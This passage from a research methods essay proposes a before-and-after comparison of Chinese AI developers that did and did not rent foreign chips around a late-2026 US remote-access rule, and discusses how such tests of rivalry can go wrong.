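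Shuffling the names assumes that they are interchangeable, but Brazil could hardly have taken China's place in a contest over AI. A stricter test would swap names only among states of similar power. If the United States and China are the only two in their class, there are two possible arrangements and the probability can't fall below a half, so a single pair of superpowers is weak evidence about causes.

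Published work often allows for less dependence than this. Garfinkel and colleagues allow a pair's errors to be correlated across years, but not the errors of two pairs that share a country. In their data, Egypt and Libya each had 11 rivalries, and Iran, Sudan and Uganda each had ten. The fixed effects for each country and year remove some of the overlap, but the reported margins of error are probably still too narrow.

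### A test built on the November 2026 rule

The American rule that restricts Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips could be used to test the effect of computing power, much as tax credits were used to test the effect of research. The rule's effect on a Chinese developer depends mostly on whether that developer was already renting foreign chips, so two similar companies can fare very differently for a reason that has little to do with how hostile either was.

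The test would compare Chinese developers that relied on rented foreign chips with those that didn't, before and after the rule. If contested computing power intensifies rivalry, the renters should become more hostile to American developers than the others do.

The researcher would estimate what share of each developer's computing power was rented abroad in September 2026, using lease announcements, data-centre operators' accounts and records of sites with Chinese tenants. Estimating a share is better than labelling each one a renter or not, because a company that rented 10% of its computing power has much less to lose than one that rented 80%. This would be the hardest part of the work because the public record is thin.

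The outcome would be how strongly each developer singled out American developers in its statements and business moves each quarter, as rated from 0 to 10 by two readers. The readers would work from documents without company names or passages about chips. Leaving out the chip passages would keep a renter's complaints about losing chips from counting as rivalry. A separate outcome, such as the time between major model releases, could test whether the renters speed up or slow down. The researcher should publish the rating rules and name the main outcome before looking at any data from 2027.

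The simplest way to set the periods is to leave out October 2026 to February 2027 entirely, because access didn't all end on the day the rule took effect. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains the 90-day deadline for existing providers, which falls on 17 February 2027. According to WilmerHale, shipments already on their way could go ahead under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days. Some renters lost access early, as Tencent did when Oracle cancelled its lease.

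Two earlier policy changes also complicate the period before the rule. BIS eased sales of H200 chips to China in January, and on 31 May it confirmed the licence requirement for Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). Companies that could no longer buy chips abroad had reason to rent them, so some renters may have been new to renting and already aggrieved. A main baseline of June to September 2026 would start after both changes, and a longer one from 2025 would show whether the two groups were already diverging.

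#### Reading the result

If the renters' average rating rises from 4.0 to 5.5 and the other developers' from 3.5 to 4.2, the estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, 1.5 − 0.7 = 0.8 points. The renters' higher starting point doesn't affect the estimate. Subtracting the 0.7 points removes the effect of whatever influenced all Chinese developers alike, such as the expiry of the trade truce.

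Because of that subtraction, the test would show no effect if the rule angered every Chinese developer equally, including those that lost nothing. A result near zero would therefore mean that losing one's own access made little difference, but it would leave open whether the rule worsened relations as a whole. The result could also be negative, because companies that hope for a licence have reason to be polite.

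The number of companies limits how strong the evidence can be. With eight developers, four of them renters, there are 70 ways to assign the label "renter", so even the most extreme result has a probability of at least 1/70, or about 0.014, if labels are assigned at random. With six developers, three of them renters, there are 20 ways, and the minimum is 0.05.

#### What could spoil it

The rule may also affect companies in the comparison group. Renters who lose foreign chips will buy more Chinese ones, leaving fewer for everyone else. According to Jones Day, the rule also requires a licence when a data centre uses the chips to train models and supplies those models to Chinese companies, so a developer that buys models trained abroad could be affected even if it rents no chips. The rule also tightens controls on chip factories and packaging firms, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets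 Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this makes production harder for chip designers without approved status, which could hurt a Chinese developer that designs its own chips. All of these would make the two groups more alike and the estimated effect too small.

The rule's exemption for recommender systems suggests a second comparison, between companies that can keep renting foreign chips because they use them to recommend videos and companies that must stop because they use them to train language models. These two groups probably resemble each other more than either resembles companies that never rented. The comparison fails if companies quietly relabel their training work as recommendation.

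The rule could also change partway through the research, because it is interim and BIS is taking comments on it until 19 January 2027.

The test would show only how developers react to losing access. It can't show why the United States and China are rivals, since the American government wrote the rule because of that rivalry. It also doesn't apply to American companies, which might respond to weaker Chinese competitors by slowing down or by trying to extend their lead.

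### How a test can go wrong

Most failures leave a trace that a researcher can look for before publishing:

| Failure | How it shows |
| --- | --- |
| The same records supply both the rivalry score and the closeness measure | The effect is almost perfect, and collapses when the rivalry score comes from another source |
| Rivalry changed the closeness | The effect shrinks or changes sign when the closeness measure comes from before the rivalry |
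| Two kinds of closeness nearly always occur together | Each estimate swings widely when the other enters the regression, while their combined effect stays steady |
| The researcher adjusts for something that closeness itself caused | The effect shrinks when the adjustment goes in, and the adjusting factor changed only after closeness did |
| One actor carries the result | The effect disappears without that actor |
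| The groups were already moving apart | The gap between them opens before the date of the change |
| The effect comes from the whole field | Adding the number of other competitors removes it |
| The effect isn't a straight line | The model misses in the same direction for all very close or all very distant pairs |

Adjusting for a result of closeness is the easiest of these mistakes to make with good intentions. In the college basketball study, for example, adjusting for the number of games may have hidden part of the effect of distance. Leaving out a real alternative cause exaggerates the effect of closeness instead, so when an adjustment sharply lowers the estimate, it may have either removed a bias or hidden part of the real effect. The order of events helps to tell which. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI before the two companies competed for customers, so a regression estimating the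 effect of market overlap should adjust for that split.

To check whether a result depends on one actor, the researcher repeats the analysis, leaving out each actor in turn. In the six-state example, leaving out China removes every rivalry, so there is nothing to estimate. If a result for ten developers disappears when OpenAI is left out, it is a finding about OpenAI rather than about developers in general.

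The linear model assumes that moving from an overlap of 0.1 to 0.2 has the same effect as moving from 0.8 to 0.9. Rivalry may instead begin only above some minimum overlap and then level off. The usual tests of linearity assume that observations are independent, but pairs of states or firms are not. *Consistent specification testing under spatial dependence* (Gupta and Qu, 2022) develops a test that allows observations to influence each other through economic or social ties, and applies it to Bloom and colleagues' data and to alliances in the Congolese civil war. The test relies on large samples, so it suits a study of all the world's states better than one of ten developers.

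A published table doesn't show how many versions of an analysis the researcher tried. With four drivers, five ways to define each and three measures of rivalry, a researcher can run 60 regressions. If none of the drivers had any effect, about three of the 60 would pass the usual 5% threshold. The most interesting patterns in the laboratory race experiment came from this kind of search. Researchers can prevent most of the problem by writing down the main outcome, the definitions and the adjustments before collecting data. Where several definitions are equally reasonable, as with markets for AI, they can report the estimate under each.
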